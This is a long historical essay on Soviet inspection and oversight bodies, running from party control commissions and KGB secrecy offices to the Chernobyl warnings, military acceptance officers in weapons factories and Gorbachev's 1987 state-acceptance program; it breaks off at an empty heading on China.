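The agents had biases of their own, so party leaders who complained about meddling inspectors were sometimes right. Moscow judged Ivan Rumiantsev, the party leader in Smolensk, by the flax harvest and factory output, so he employed capable people with suspect pasts. But it judged the commission's agent there, Leonid Paparde, by how many people he investigated and expelled. Paparde saw enemies everywhere, and once kept several district secretaries in his office from one in the morning until daybreak. In 1937 he expelled one of Rumiantsev's officials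 from the party even though the secret police in Moscow had said they had nothing against the man.

The commission's best-documented success came in Saratov in 1935. The regional party leader, Krinitskii, was expelling too many members during a check of party documents and had fired 26 of his 37 district secretaries without consulting Moscow. He ignored the commission's local agents, so they reported him to the Central Committee, even though he was a member. The Politburo sent Andrei Zhdanov, a Central Committee secretary, who publicly rebuked Krinitskii and defended the agents.

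Krinitskii kept his post, however. He had protested that the commission was becoming "a second center" of power, and other regional leaders evidently agreed. In March 1936 they persuaded Stalin to limit its powers. Its agents now had to tell regional party leaders their work plans and could no longer give orders to district committees. The commission's head, Nikolai Yezhov, also made the agents responsible for whether officials carried out Moscow's decisions. This gave them a reason to hide failures, since a report that a region had missed its plan would count against the inspector too.

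Stalin broke the regional leaders' power in 1937 by having nearly all of them arrested. Paparde briefly took over as second secretary in Smolensk before the police arrested him too. He was shot in August 1938 after a 15-minute trial. By 1939, the regional party committees had taken over much of the commission's local work, and its remaining officials worked under them. Getty concludes that Stalin could govern the way he wanted only by force, because he never managed to build a routine system of checks.

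### State controllers and party investigators

In 1940 Stalin created a separate commissariat to check how the state's money and materials were being used, which mattered more as war approached. It became the Ministry of State Control in 1946. Lev Mekhlis, a loyal former aide of Stalin's, headed it until 1950, except during most of the war. His inspectors belonged to the central government, so a provincial party secretary could not appoint them, but their powers were limited. In 1946 the ministry asked for the right to conduct criminal investigations and send cases directly to court, but Stalin refused.

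Markevich, in *How Much Control is Enough?*, finds that Stalin's decisions about inspection were consistent with trying to get the most control for what inspection cost. Doubts about inspectors' loyalty encouraged Stalin to create several agencies. But he also had to consider whether powerful inspectorates would become rival centers of authority and produce a "chaos of orders." An official who received conflicting instructions from a minister and an inspector might obey neither.

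The Party Control Commission continued to investigate party members, who included most Soviet managers. In the late 1950s it received 10,000 or more petitions a year and chose about 1,000 of them for investigation, according to Harrison. It sent the rest back to local authorities, who were often the people the petitioners were trying to bypass.

An investigator would interview witnesses, review any earlier inquiry and recommend what to do. This happened in secret and before any trial, because the party did not allow its members to appear in court until it had investigated and expelled them. The party therefore had the first decision about whether a manager who had broken the law would face a judge. It also avoided the embarrassment of seeing its members on trial.

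The party often preferred to keep offenders in their jobs. Managers had to break rules to meet their plans, so their superiors could find compromising evidence about almost anyone. Harrison points out that superiors could use this evidence to control managers without punishing them. An inspector's discovery could therefore give a superior more control over a manager without fixing the original problem.

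### Shelepin's committee and nine million volunteers

Khrushchev returned to Lenin's design in November 1962 by creating a joint Party-State Control Committee. Its chairman, Alexander Shelepin, had run the KGB and was also a secretary of the Central Committee and a deputy head of the government. His inspectors could investigate, punish and dismiss people in every branch of the economy and administration. These powers also let Shelepin remove opponents and reward supporters, as Adams explains in *Institutional Change in the 1970s*. She thinks a shrewd chairman might have used the committee to challenge the party's Secretariat.

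Shelepin helped remove Khrushchev in October 1964 and joined the party's top leadership the following month, although there is little sign that his committee took part in the plot. In December 1965 his rivals replaced the committee with the People's Control Committee, which was no longer formally a party body. Its new chairman, Pavel Kovanov, lacked Shelepin's personal authority.

The new committee's leadership had less power than its predecessor's, but its volunteer inspectors grew from about 5 million in 1965 to 9.5 million in January 1976. They worked in groups and posts in factories, farms, schools and offices, and their fellow workers elected them at meetings. Yet more than 90 percent of the groups' chairmen held positions in the local party organization. A volunteer who wanted to expose a manager might therefore have to persuade a chairman who shared responsibility for that manager's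 results.

In one success, Leningrad inspectors found in 1971 that the Proletariat plant had raised its prices and concentrated on its most profitable products to make its output look better. The plant had reported a 19.2 percent rise in labor productivity, but the true figure was 8.9 percent, and the volume of goods had fallen for two years. The city's control committee fined the plant 78,000 rubles and demanded a new plan based on the committee's own calculations. This account comes from the head of the committee, who had an interest in advertising its work, but the detailed figures and the fine suggest a real investigation.

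Another example shows how inspectors could use technical knowledge. Grekhov, an engineer and volunteer inspector in Leningrad's Elektrosila group of factories, learned from inspectors at another plant that an axle for a large generator would be late. He invented a new way to test axles that shortened the process by half a year, and the part arrived on time. People who understood the machine had shared information directly, without going through a ministry. But Grekhov told Adams that inspectors at both plants shared the goal of finishing the generator. The new test may have been sound, but an inspector whose goal is to finish on schedule is poorly placed to argue for a delay.

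In 1975, Adams interviewed more than 60 inspection officials and workers with the committee's cooperation, and was impressed by the committee's growing role. Officials told her that the government sent all draft laws to the committee for advice. The committee could also order ministers to cut excess staff, but repeated checks showed that they did not always comply. That year, the party criticized inspectors in Latvia for recording shortcomings mechanically without getting anyone to correct them.

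The volunteers also focused on shortages, waste and theft at enterprises, which a Soviet jurist estimated in 1975 caused no more than 1 percent of the economy's losses. The jurist attributed the rest to officials who did their jobs badly, for example by delivering goods late or allowing defective output. The committee survived into Gorbachev's rule, but he evidently did not think it had solved the quality problem, because in 1987 he placed new state quality inspectors in factories.

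### What happened to people who complained

All these bodies needed people inside factories and farms to report problems. Soviet leaders praised such people, and a 1947 law made it a crime not to report the theft of state property. In *Whistle-blowing in the Soviet Union* (1985), Nicholas Lampert studied what happened to them by following 70 cases that appeared in the national press between 1979 and 1983. Harrison's *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?* (2009) sets out the results.

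Of the 80 people accused of wrongdoing, 64 received some penalty, most often a reprimand. But 39 of the 66 complainants suffered retaliation. Twenty-six complainants, or 39 percent, lost their jobs at least temporarily, compared with 20 percent of the accused. Fourteen of the 26 got their jobs back and kept them.

These cases are not typical. Newspapers probably chose complaints that had merit, which would exaggerate how often wrongdoers were punished. People also tended to write to the national press after local officials had ignored or mistreated them, so retaliation would seem more common than it was. But Lampert's explanation for the retaliation does not depend on the exact figures. When a manager falsified output, the workers often got bonuses too, so a complaint threatened their pay as well as the manager's career. Local party leaders wanted to protect their region's reputation and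 could easily portray a lone critic as a troublemaker.

A complaint was more likely to succeed if it blamed particular people rather than the Soviet system. Publication also helped, because everyone assumed that criticism which passed the censors had approval from higher officials, so local leaders had to respond. Most of all, the complainant needed someone outside the local network to take an interest.

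In the 1950s a pensioner named Nikolaenko wrote to newspapers about abuses on a collective farm in southern Uzbekistan. In March 1958 the farm's chairman sent tractors to plow up his garden. The local KGB officer then collected statements that Nikolaenko had threatened to murder officials, and the police arrested him. A court twice rejected the case, so the prosecutor sent him to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, where the doctors found him sane. By the time he was released that December, his daughter had lost her job and the family had fled the area.

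Nikolaenko appealed to the Party Control Commission, which sent an investigator named Fedorenko. In 1959 Fedorenko confirmed much of what Nikolaenko had written and uncovered a larger fraud. Local leaders had concealed more than 10,000 acres of cotton fields in both 1956 and 1957 to make the harvest per acre look higher, and had won medals for the inflated yields. Moscow had already received anonymous letters about this and passed them to the provincial party committee, which passed them to the local committee, which filed them away.

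Nikolaenko succeeded because a judge and several psychiatrists refused to cooperate with his enemies. Harrison thinks Moscow also had its own reason to act, since it could not risk letting a local KGB officer side with local bosses. Even so, few people are known to have been punished. In March 1959 Uzbekistan's chief prosecutor fired the local prosecutor who had pursued Nikolaenko and disciplined an investigator. The only specific punishment recorded after Fedorenko's inquiry is the demotion of one party secretary.

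### Why the strong inspectorates did not last

The power to open any file and dismiss any official can also be used against political rivals. Stalin's allies used it against his opponents in the 1920s, and Shelepin's rivals feared that he would use it against them. A leader could avoid this by weakening the inspectors, but weaker inspectors depended on the cooperation of the people they were checking. Soviet leaders also needed provincial bosses to deliver grain and steel, and a boss who spent his time answering inspectors' questions could blame the inspectors when he missed his targets.

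China's central inspection tours reduce one of these dangers because the teams go home after a few months, before they can become a second government in a province. But the country's leader still decides how much power the inspectors have and whom they may examine.

The Soviet successes suggest that an inspectorate only had to be much more powerful than its target. A city committee could fine one factory, but the Party Control Commission needed the Politburo's help to deal with the leader of Saratov. None of these cases involved a project that the country's leader was personally promoting. In 1959 the commission investigated a pensioner's complaint from a farm some 3,200 kilometers away. In the same period it neglected warnings of fraud in agriculture, while officials in Ryazan, only 185 kilometers from Moscow, were faking the meat deliveries that Khrushchev had praised.

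## Secrecy offices and security officers inside Soviet institutes

The Party Control Commission's investigators usually arrived after somebody had complained, but the security police, called the KGB from 1954, were already there. In every important Soviet workplace, they supervised an office that guarded secret papers, and they recruited informants among the staff. The officers and informants also reported problems, and their reports could reach the leadership without passing through the ministry that ran the workplace.

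### The first department

The Soviet government created these offices in 1922 as "secret departments" and renamed them first departments in 1965. Harrison writes in *Secret Leviathan* that party members staffed them under the supervision of the security police. Employees could see a secret only if their work required it. Each department registered every secret document to a named person at every stage, from author to courier, reader and archive. Secret papers traveled separately from ordinary mail, and only people the police had vetted could handle them.

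In a research institute, a scientist with clearance wrote up secret work in a numbered notebook, which the first department handed out in the morning and locked away at night. An article for an open journal needed a certificate that it contained no secrets, and people who knew important secrets could rarely travel abroad. The authorities also distrusted copying. In the early 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at the Institute of Crystallography, designed a photocopier, and his colleagues asked him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB found out, it ordered the institute to dismantle the machine.

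The best evidence on clearances comes from Lithuania, then a Soviet republic, whose KGB archives are now open. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) reports that in 1971 about a quarter of the 16,000 people at its ten or so most sensitive facilities had clearance. The KGB turned down about 7 percent of the people managers proposed for clearance. It had no good way to measure loyalty, so it relied heavily on family history and conduct during the war. In the city of Panevėžys in 1972, it held 128 pieces of compromising evidence against 79 people in senior posts, but only three of these pieces concerned recent suspicious behavior. This vetting could exclude a good engineer because a relative had fled abroad, and it did not show whether an engineer would report a fault.

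Government bodies also kept secrets from one another. In August 1948, Finance Ministry officials preparing the national budget asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards its labor camps had. The Interior Ministry refused because too many people at the Finance Ministry and the banks would see the numbers. Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In the 1930s, some civilian ministries hid illegal bonuses from auditors by labeling the money secret under a rule meant to guard against foreign spies.

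### Paperwork, fear and a missing budget

Harrison sorted 1,003 management files of the Lithuanian KGB, from 1954 to 1982, by subject. At least a third dealt with tracking secret documents through inventories, receipts, transfer certificates and audits. These records were secret, so clerks had to track them too. If the figure is typical, secrecy was about ten times as great a burden as it was in the US government in 2010. Harrison warns that the figure may not be typical, because the files may not show how officers spent their time and nobody has made the same count for other bodies, such as the Ministry of Light Industry.

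The harm done by fear is easier to see after June 1947, when a law set severe penalties for sharing secrets by accident. The existence and location of each labor camp were secret, so a camp commandant risked prison whenever he ordered food, shipped timber or used a bank account, because doing so revealed that the camp existed. Commandants complained in writing to their superiors, who then had to deal with the problem too. The superiors set up one working group after another, but for years none of the proposed solutions was adopted. The instructions for applying the law were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to follow.

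The camps kept running because officials found ways around the law and the panic faded. But the episode shows that fear does not always silence subordinates. It led them to send many letters to the top about a real problem, which protected the letter writers but did not get the problem fixed.

Secrecy did more lasting damage to the leaders' knowledge of their own military spending. Around 1960, as arms control talks with the United States began, the government started publishing a false defense budget. By 1980 the official figure was 17.1 billion rubles, less than the population spent on sugar and sweets, while the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated 94 billion. Only about four people were supposed to know the true figure, and Åslund (2023), in a review of *Secret Leviathan*, notes that by the 1970s most Politburo members were not among them.

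When Mikhail Gorbachev decided in 1986 to publish the real figure for military spending, nobody knew what it was. The army bought weapons for far less than they cost to make, and hidden subsidies scattered across the budget covered the difference, so no one could quickly add them up. Officials' first total was so small that they expected foreigners to laugh at it, and they postponed publication for two years. In May 1989, Gorbachev announced 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4 percent of national output, which was still below even moderate Western estimates.

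Harrison's account rests mainly on the papers of one arms control official, Vitalii Kataev, which show that officials were reluctant to disclose the true figure and also didn't know it. The chief of the general staff worried that true prices would upset foreign customers for Soviet weapons, and a senior party official proposed inventing a more believable number. Still, no one in the documents gives the correct figure, even in private. Managers who reported false output earlier in Soviet history at least knew the real number. Here the government, which had set out to deceive its enemies, could not give its own leader the correct figure.

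### Was war the reason?

In *The myth of Leviathan* (2024), Dmitry Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, disputes Harrison's view that Soviet secrecy came from the Bolsheviks' years as an underground party and their wish to hold on to power. If that were so, Fomin argues, the 1920s would have been the most secretive period, because the old conspirators were still in charge, but they were the most open. The government stopped publishing statistics in the 1930s as it prepared for war, with military spending rising from 2.3 percent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 percent in 1932. It resumed publishing statistical yearbooks in 1957, once it had nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. Britain and Germany also hid their economic statistics during the Second World War.

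Foreign spies were looking for Soviet secrets. Fomin describes how American intelligence obtained a winter hat from someone who had been to the closed nuclear site Tomsk-7, and worked out from the dust on it that the site was making plutonium. *The history of secrecy in the context of wars* (Fomin, 2026) presents secrecy as standard practice for states at war, whatever their ideology.

The timing is a good argument for Fomin's view of economic statistics. It is a weaker argument about secrets with little military value, such as the existence of the censor's office, which Soviet books hardly mentioned between the late 1930s and the late 1980s. The dispute is mostly about motives. The general secretary cannot find a hidden budget whether his predecessors meant to hide it from the Americans or from the public.

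Harrison accepts that a little secrecy makes a state more capable by keeping out troublemakers. Åslund doubts that even a little secrecy helps, and points to the Nordic countries, which have been unusually open since the 18th century and are among the best governed in the world.

### The KGB's warnings about Chernobyl

The Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine is the best test of how well the KGB reported bad news, because Ukraine has released hundreds of KGB documents about the plant. An agent's report from the plant could reach the leaders of Ukraine's KGB, and through them the republic's party leadership, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

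The agents and officers reported bad construction early on. In April 1973, the head of the KGB in the Kiev region wrote to the regional party secretary about faulty concrete work, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident, 1986*. Files from 1971 to 1981 also mention 29 emergency shutdowns, eight of them reportedly the staff's fault, according to The Moscow Times (2016).

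On December 19, 1978, the captain who ran the KGB's Chernobyl district office sent his superiors in Kiev a long list of faults in the plant's second reactor unit. *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (Klockko 1978) drew on about a dozen informants, most identified by code names. Columns in the turbine hall stood up to 100 millimeters out of line. Some concrete slabs rested on 2 centimeters of beam or less, instead of the 5 or 6 in the design. A deputy head of construction had ordered workers to bury foundations with damaged waterproofing, so groundwater could get in and carry radioactivity out. A commission of engineers and inspectors, set up at the KGB's suggestion, had confirmed many of the faults.

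Klockko had already told the construction managers, who had done nothing. The second unit started up on the day he signed the report.

The warning reached Moscow two months later, and on February 21, 1979, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, sent a short version to the party's Central Committee. This version, *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (Andropov, 1979), kept the captain's measurements, the names of the managers, the risk of contamination and his count of 170 injured workers. It was remarkably accurate by the standards of Soviet reporting. But it left out that inspectors had repeatedly demanded repairs and the managers had ignored them, which was the best reason not to leave the matter to the people who ran the project. Andropov also told Ukraine's party leadership, and he ended by stating that he was writing for information only.

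Replies in the archive show that the Central Committee acted on the KGB's report on Chernobyl. The introduction to *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* gives a common but mistaken account, that the committee simply filed the report away. On the committee's instructions, the minister of power, Pyotr Neporozhny, formed a commission under one of his deputies, which spent March 5 and 6 at the plant. Ukraine's party leader also sent Neporozhny a coded telegram asking for a ministry commission, according to LB.ua.

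The commission agreed that the builders had departed from the design. It set a timetable for the remaining repairs and found nothing to stop the plant from operating. The ministry's letter describes a check of the first unit, but the KGB had complained about the second. V. Frolov, the Central Committee official who handled the case, did not mention this discrepancy. On March 23, 30 days after the KGB's complaint, he reported that the commission had examined the KGB's facts and that specialists saw "no obstacles" to running the plant.

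Some of the repairs may have been real, and the ministry's engineers knew more about power stations than the KGB did. But Frolov relied on the ministry's word, and the ministry had inspected a plant it was building itself.

The 1979 report did not predict the disaster, although people often cite it as if it did. The reactor that exploded on April 26, 1986 was in the fourth unit, and the crooked columns in the second unit had nothing to do with the explosion. If the ministry had fixed every fault on Klockko's list, the fourth reactor would still have had the defects that destroyed it.

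### A shutdown that could speed up the reaction

Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods in slows the chain reaction, and an emergency shutdown pushes them all in at once. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod came back down and the graphite pushed out that water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rod took 18 seconds to go in fully.

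The effect was dangerous only if operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. They measured their safety reserve by how many rods' worth of absorption remained in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that with a reserve of seven rods, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Soviet specialists had learned much of this before 1986. The main source is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which the agency's expert advisory group revised its earlier findings. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission, which found two occasions when the danger was known but the plants kept working as before.

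The first followed an accident on November 30, 1975, that released radioactivity from an RBMK reactor near Leningrad. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one of the fuel tubes. But experts at the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design and also made nuclear weapons, evidently understood that the design was to blame. In 1976 they recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Nobody had installed one by 1986, and the people who ran the other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the accident.

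After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required operators to shut down an RBMK if the reserve fell below 15 control rods. The staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power even across the core, according to an account in Nuclear Engineering International. They did not know that with too few rods in the core, the reactor's power could rise out of control. On the night of the accident, the reserve fell below 15 while they were preparing a test. The control room had no display that showed the reserve, and the computer that calculated it was 50 meters away and took 10 to 15 minutes.

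The second occasion came in late 1983, when physicists measured the effect of the graphite directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and the fourth unit at Chernobyl. The reactor's chief designer told all the RBMK plants about the problem and promised to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the limit never came into force. Apparently, many specialists thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and INSAG-7 concluded that the matter "was forgotten".

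Secrecy explains the first failure much better than the second. After 1975, the responsible ministry knew the truth and gave operators a false explanation. In 1983 the finding circulated, at least among plant managements, but was neglected through complacency. A strong regulator might have pressed the designer to make the promised changes, but until 1984 the state committee for nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

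It is also uncertain how much the operators would have done differently. INSAG-7 criticizes them for changing the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. It also cautions that no one may ever know exactly what started the final surge, though it considers the shutdown probably decisive. But an operator who knew that pressing the button with the rods out could blow up the reactor would have had a far stronger reason to keep them in.

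The leadership learned about the design within ten weeks of the explosion. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) uses Politburo minutes to show that on July 3, 1986, the head of the government's investigation told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". In August, Soviet scientists told a meeting of foreign experts in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident, and did not mention the control rods. Some Western analysts, who had no access to the plant, then could not reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data. They looked for a missing cause and in about a year worked out the effect of the rods, which Chernobyl's operators had not been told about before the accident. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987.

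### What security officers noticed

The KGB kept reporting from Chernobyl after 1979. A tube burst in the first unit during a trial start on September 9, 1982, and the KGB (1982) in Kiev sent Moscow an urgent message the next day. In May 1983, Samoilov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, wrote in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country. He explained that their oldest units had no system for flooding an overheating core, and that builders could not add a protective shell around an RBMK. Someone underlined this passage. Samoilov did not mention the control rods, whose effect the physicists measured about six months later.

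It is unclear how far these two reports circulated. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes only two Central Committee papers from before the accident, Andropov's report and Frolov's reply. The list has only six entries and may be incomplete.

Finding technical faults was a minor part of the KGB's work. In Harrison's Lithuanian files, the tracking of secrets was the largest subject, followed by police work and foreigners, while all economic matters together made up 8 percent. A 1970s textbook for KGB trainees defined the "regime of secrecy" as rules that limit people's access to secret documents and activities. An officer with this training would look for leaks, sabotage and disloyalty, and would tend to blame a hazard on somebody's actions.

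Klockko's report, for example, accused two named managers of "consciously" breaking the rules to finish sooner, and listed late wages that might cause a strike alongside the bad concrete. Such an officer was well placed to report faults on a building site, because a worker can see that a column is crooked, an inspector can measure it, and somebody gave the order to carry on. The graphite on the control rods, by contrast, was part of the design, and no one at the plant had broken a rule by installing it. Samoilov's memo shows that the KGB could report a design problem when specialists explained it, but it depended on those explanations and had few means of judging which of the specialists' worries mattered most.

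Klockko's superiors were in the KGB, so neither the construction managers nor the district party secretary could stop his report from reaching Moscow. Soviet inspectors often lacked this protection. But Klockko had no similar way to reach engineers at other plants, and the KGB's main task in the nuclear industry was to keep such people from learning more than their own jobs required. The first department would have investigated an engineer from Leningrad who told a friend at Chernobyl what had really happened in 1975.

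## Military inspectors inside weapons factories

Soviet military representatives were officers and civilian specialists who worked full time inside weapons factories and could refuse to accept a tank or a shell. The KGB captain at Chernobyl, by contrast, could report a crooked column but could not stop anyone from building on it. The representatives worked for the defense ministry, which bought the weapons and whose soldiers would suffer if a weapon failed.

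The tsar's artillery service set up an acceptance system in 1862. In 1926, the Red Army planned to send arms factories 16 to 18 "military assistants" who could only give advice. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) dates the modern system to a statute of February 1930. A few weeks before the statute, the chief of armament had complained that the army had no special staff to check industry's work.

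### From specification to acceptance

An order began with a specification of the weapon and how to make it. The defense ministry and the industrial ministry agreed on the specification, and neither could change it alone. During production, the military representative could go anywhere on the site, day or night, and read any document about the work. The factory's quality department checked the finished goods first. Then the representative inspected and tested them, and accepted or rejected them.

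A factory could repair rejected goods and present them again. Under the model contract for 1940, a factory that thought the representative was wrong had five days to object in writing, and the two sides then met. Until the representative accepted the goods, the factory was behind on its contract and its plan, so it could lose revenue and its managers and workers could lose their bonuses. The representative could also halt production, but not merely to put pressure on the management.

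It mattered who employed the inspector, because a factory's director could put pressure on the staff of its own quality department and fire them. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, used once-secret records from the late 1920s to the late 1940s to compare these departments with the military inspectors. The head of one quality department refused to pass defective goods without a written order from the director. The director gave way, then fired him two months later. Another department head tried to send the ministry a telegram about such pressure, but his director stopped it. When quality chiefs from the armament factories met in 1947, they agreed unanimously that their staff should ideally be free of the directors' influence.

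Military representatives were also better paid. At one factory, the quality department's staff averaged 400 rubles a month, while the representatives' civilian employees earned 600 and the officers up to 2,000. The army considered it normal for acceptance work to take up no more than half of the representatives' time. One quality chief complained that a team of five needed 40 minutes to make its decisions and could sit idle for the rest of the day.

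By 1940 there were more than 20,000 representatives and support staff, compared with an estimated two or three thousand in 1938. The rise is so steep that the two counts may not cover the same people. During the war, the defense ministry rejected three proposals to merge its inspection staffs and free officers for the front, arguing that quality would suffer.

### How much they rejected

In the first nine months of 1940, a munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its quality department scrapped 2.74 percent of them, and the military representative scrapped another 10.5 percent. At two armament factories in 1946 and 1947, representatives rejected more than 40 percent of output. In March 1938, a representative rejected another factory's entire monthly output because of badly installed electric plugs.

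Rejection usually led to repairs rather than scrap. In early 1934, the Tula gun factory presented 3,000 carbines for acceptance a total of 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each. Almost every tank also got through in the end. Across the tank industry in July 1943, representatives accepted 99 percent of the tanks supplied, many of them with known defects. These are the figures for one of the main tank factories:

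| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no defects | 7% | 14% | 29% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks that needed a second test | 36% | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The factory had been assembled from plants evacuated from five cities, so its poor start is not surprising. The representatives let through tanks they would probably have refused in peacetime, but they recorded the defects, so the army could know what it was getting. Even so, by one historian's count, technical faults caused 12 percent of all Soviet tank losses during the war.

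Markevich and Harrison explain the persistent rejections with a simple model. Each time, the army expects the quality it got last time plus an improvement, *γ*. It rejects a share of the goods equal to the shortfall multiplied by *β*, which measures how strict it is. The factory would prefer to supply some minimum quality, *q*<sub>0</sub>, but raises it by *α* times the share rejected last time. When the two sides settle down,

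share rejected = *βγ*, and quality = *q*<sub>0</sub> + *αβγ*.

Suppose that *β* is 0.02 per point of quality, *γ* is 10 points and *α* is 20 points. The army then rejects 20 percent of the goods and gets quality 4 points above the minimum. If it expects twice the improvement, it gets 8 points but has to reject 40 percent. It cannot keep getting stricter, because it needs weapons and because quality swings up and down instead of settling if *αβ* exceeds one half. The army may therefore have to reject more goods to get better quality, so a high rejection rate does not necessarily mean that inspection has failed.

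### Pressure to give way

Under Soviet law, managers could go to prison for supplying bad goods, but military representatives seldom got anyone punished. In 1933 one representative asked the party committee at an aircraft factory to act against people who knowingly tolerated defective parts, but the committee did not. Managers at the same factory received a reprimand for poor work in 1934 and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the previous year's plan.

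Managers could retaliate against military representatives who rejected their products. In April 1938, at the height of Stalin's purges, a workshop chief wrote to Nikolai Yezhov, by then head of the secret police, accusing a representative named Mikhailov of sabotage and claiming that he had scrapped good parts. The industrial ministry held its own inquiry, upheld the charge and added that Mikhailov had links to arrested "enemies of the people". His fate is unknown, but other representatives could see the risk of being strict. Such complaints did not always succeed. In 1946 a director complained that he was being forced to destroy good products, but a commission from three government bodies found that all of them were substandard.

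Representatives also depended on the factories for housing, offices and consumer goods, although the rules forbade them to accept any benefit from industry. A secret police report from 1933 suggests that suppliers commonly set money aside to pay them, and the defense ministry banned such payments three times in the next six years. Yet Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of bribery. In 1936 a director offered a representative cash to accept lower standards on an urgent order of munitions for Spain, and the representative reported him. Many files remain secret, so the available records may understate corruption.

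Inspectors found the army's need for weapons harder to resist than a bribe. Most factories had no competitor the army could turn to, and could even refuse its orders. In 1938 the only supplier of a lubricating device for artillery turned down a contract because its workshop was being rebuilt, and began selling off the equipment needed to make the device. When the defense ministry asked the government to force factories to accept orders, the government typically did nothing, according to *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* (Harrison and Markevich, 2008).

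Military representatives in Soviet weapons factories bargained with managers. They were strict about quality but helped factories hide late deliveries. In 1944 a representative and a director signed a telegram reporting that an armament factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan, although both knew that the figure included part of May's output. Senior officials in the army and in industry had approved it. Military representatives had reported only two of all the cases of *pripiski* (falsely inflated output reports) that party investigators found in the defense industry.

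This bargain worked fairly well for the army, which got better weapons a few weeks late and was kept well informed by its representatives. But the representatives misled Stalin by certifying false delivery figures that he might have expected them to check.

### Hiding what weapons cost

Military representatives were also supposed to check what weapons cost to make. By law, a factory's price was its production cost plus a fixed margin, so the army could not tell whether a price was fair without knowing the cost. Harrison found that in the 1930s, managers repeatedly withheld these costs, citing secrecy. They also did not disclose how much they could produce if war broke out, and designers used secrecy to keep potential buyers and competitors away from their projects.

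If a gun cost 100,000 rubles to make and the margin was 5 percent, the correct price was 105,000 rubles, but a factory that claimed a cost of 120,000 could charge 126,000. The army often appealed for the real figures, and industrial officials stalled. Press reports suggest that factories were still overstating their costs half a century later.

The Soviet army, as the buyer, had a legal right to the factory's information and had its own staff inside the building. These representatives could measure a gun barrel without the director's help, but they had to rely mainly on the factory's accounts to learn what it cost to make.

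### The same inspection in civilian factories

In January 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev extended this kind of inspection to about 1,500 civilian enterprises through a program called *gospriemka*, or "state acceptance". It covered only 3 percent of industrial enterprises, but these produced a fifth of industrial output and 60 percent of civilian machinery, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), which relied mostly on the Soviet press. Like military representatives, the new inspectors were independent of the factories, but they worked for the state rather than for the customer.

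Inspection had an immediate effect. In January and February, inspectors held back an average of 10 to 20 percent of output for repair. Industrial production fell, and growth for the first quarter as a whole was only 0.6 percent. Bad weather and transport problems contributed, and new financial rules took effect at many enterprises at the same time, so inspection was not the only cause.

Workers also lost their bonuses when goods were rejected. One brigade leader wrote that average earnings had dropped by 30 percent and that 20 people had retired within two months. Soviet newspapers reported at least five work stoppages. At an instruments plant in Kazakhstan, workers refused to continue working after none of their truck scales passed inspection. Workers did not cause many of the faults. A party journal blamed management for 80 percent of quality problems, and many plants relied on suppliers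 that had no state inspectors and sent them bad parts.

From March, factories found ways around the inspectors. One delayed checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. A director reused old approval stamps on rejected goods. At least four plants called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then shipped what they made. Another plant sent the same defective scales back to an inspector four times in one day until he passed them. Inspectors also relaxed their standards so plants could meet their targets, and officials granted "temporary" exemptions. A television factory in Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they recorded.

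By the fall of 1987, inspectors were refusing very little. They refused 0.5 percent of output in September and 0.3 percent in October, according to official Soviet figures translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988). Some products had higher rates, including washing machines at 6.1 percent and television sets at 2.6 percent. Inspectors refused 90 million rubles' worth of goods in those two months but permanently rejected only 45 million rubles' worth in the first ten months of the year, so most refused goods must have passed later.

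Rejections could fall because goods had improved or because inspectors had become less strict. The factories had made some real improvements, such as building their own measuring instruments and paying smaller bonuses for goods that failed the first inspection. But the CIA also saw signs of an unofficial compromise. It could not tell whether Moscow had quietly eased its demands or local resistance had led inspectors to relent. Gorbachev wanted factories to improve quality, install new machinery and produce more at the same time. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988) reported that the inspections had contributed to a bad year for machine builders, and that Soviet officials admitted to little progress toward "world standards".

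*Gospriemka* is an imperfect natural experiment because it had no comparison group and other reforms happened at the same time. It still suggests that making inspectors independent of the factory director was not enough. Military representatives who accepted a bad gun might hear from the regiment that had to fire it, while civilian inspectors heard nothing from the people who bought bad televisions. One Moscow woman saved for three years for a television with the inspectors' stamp. Its legs were different lengths, so it wobbled, and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

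### China's military representatives

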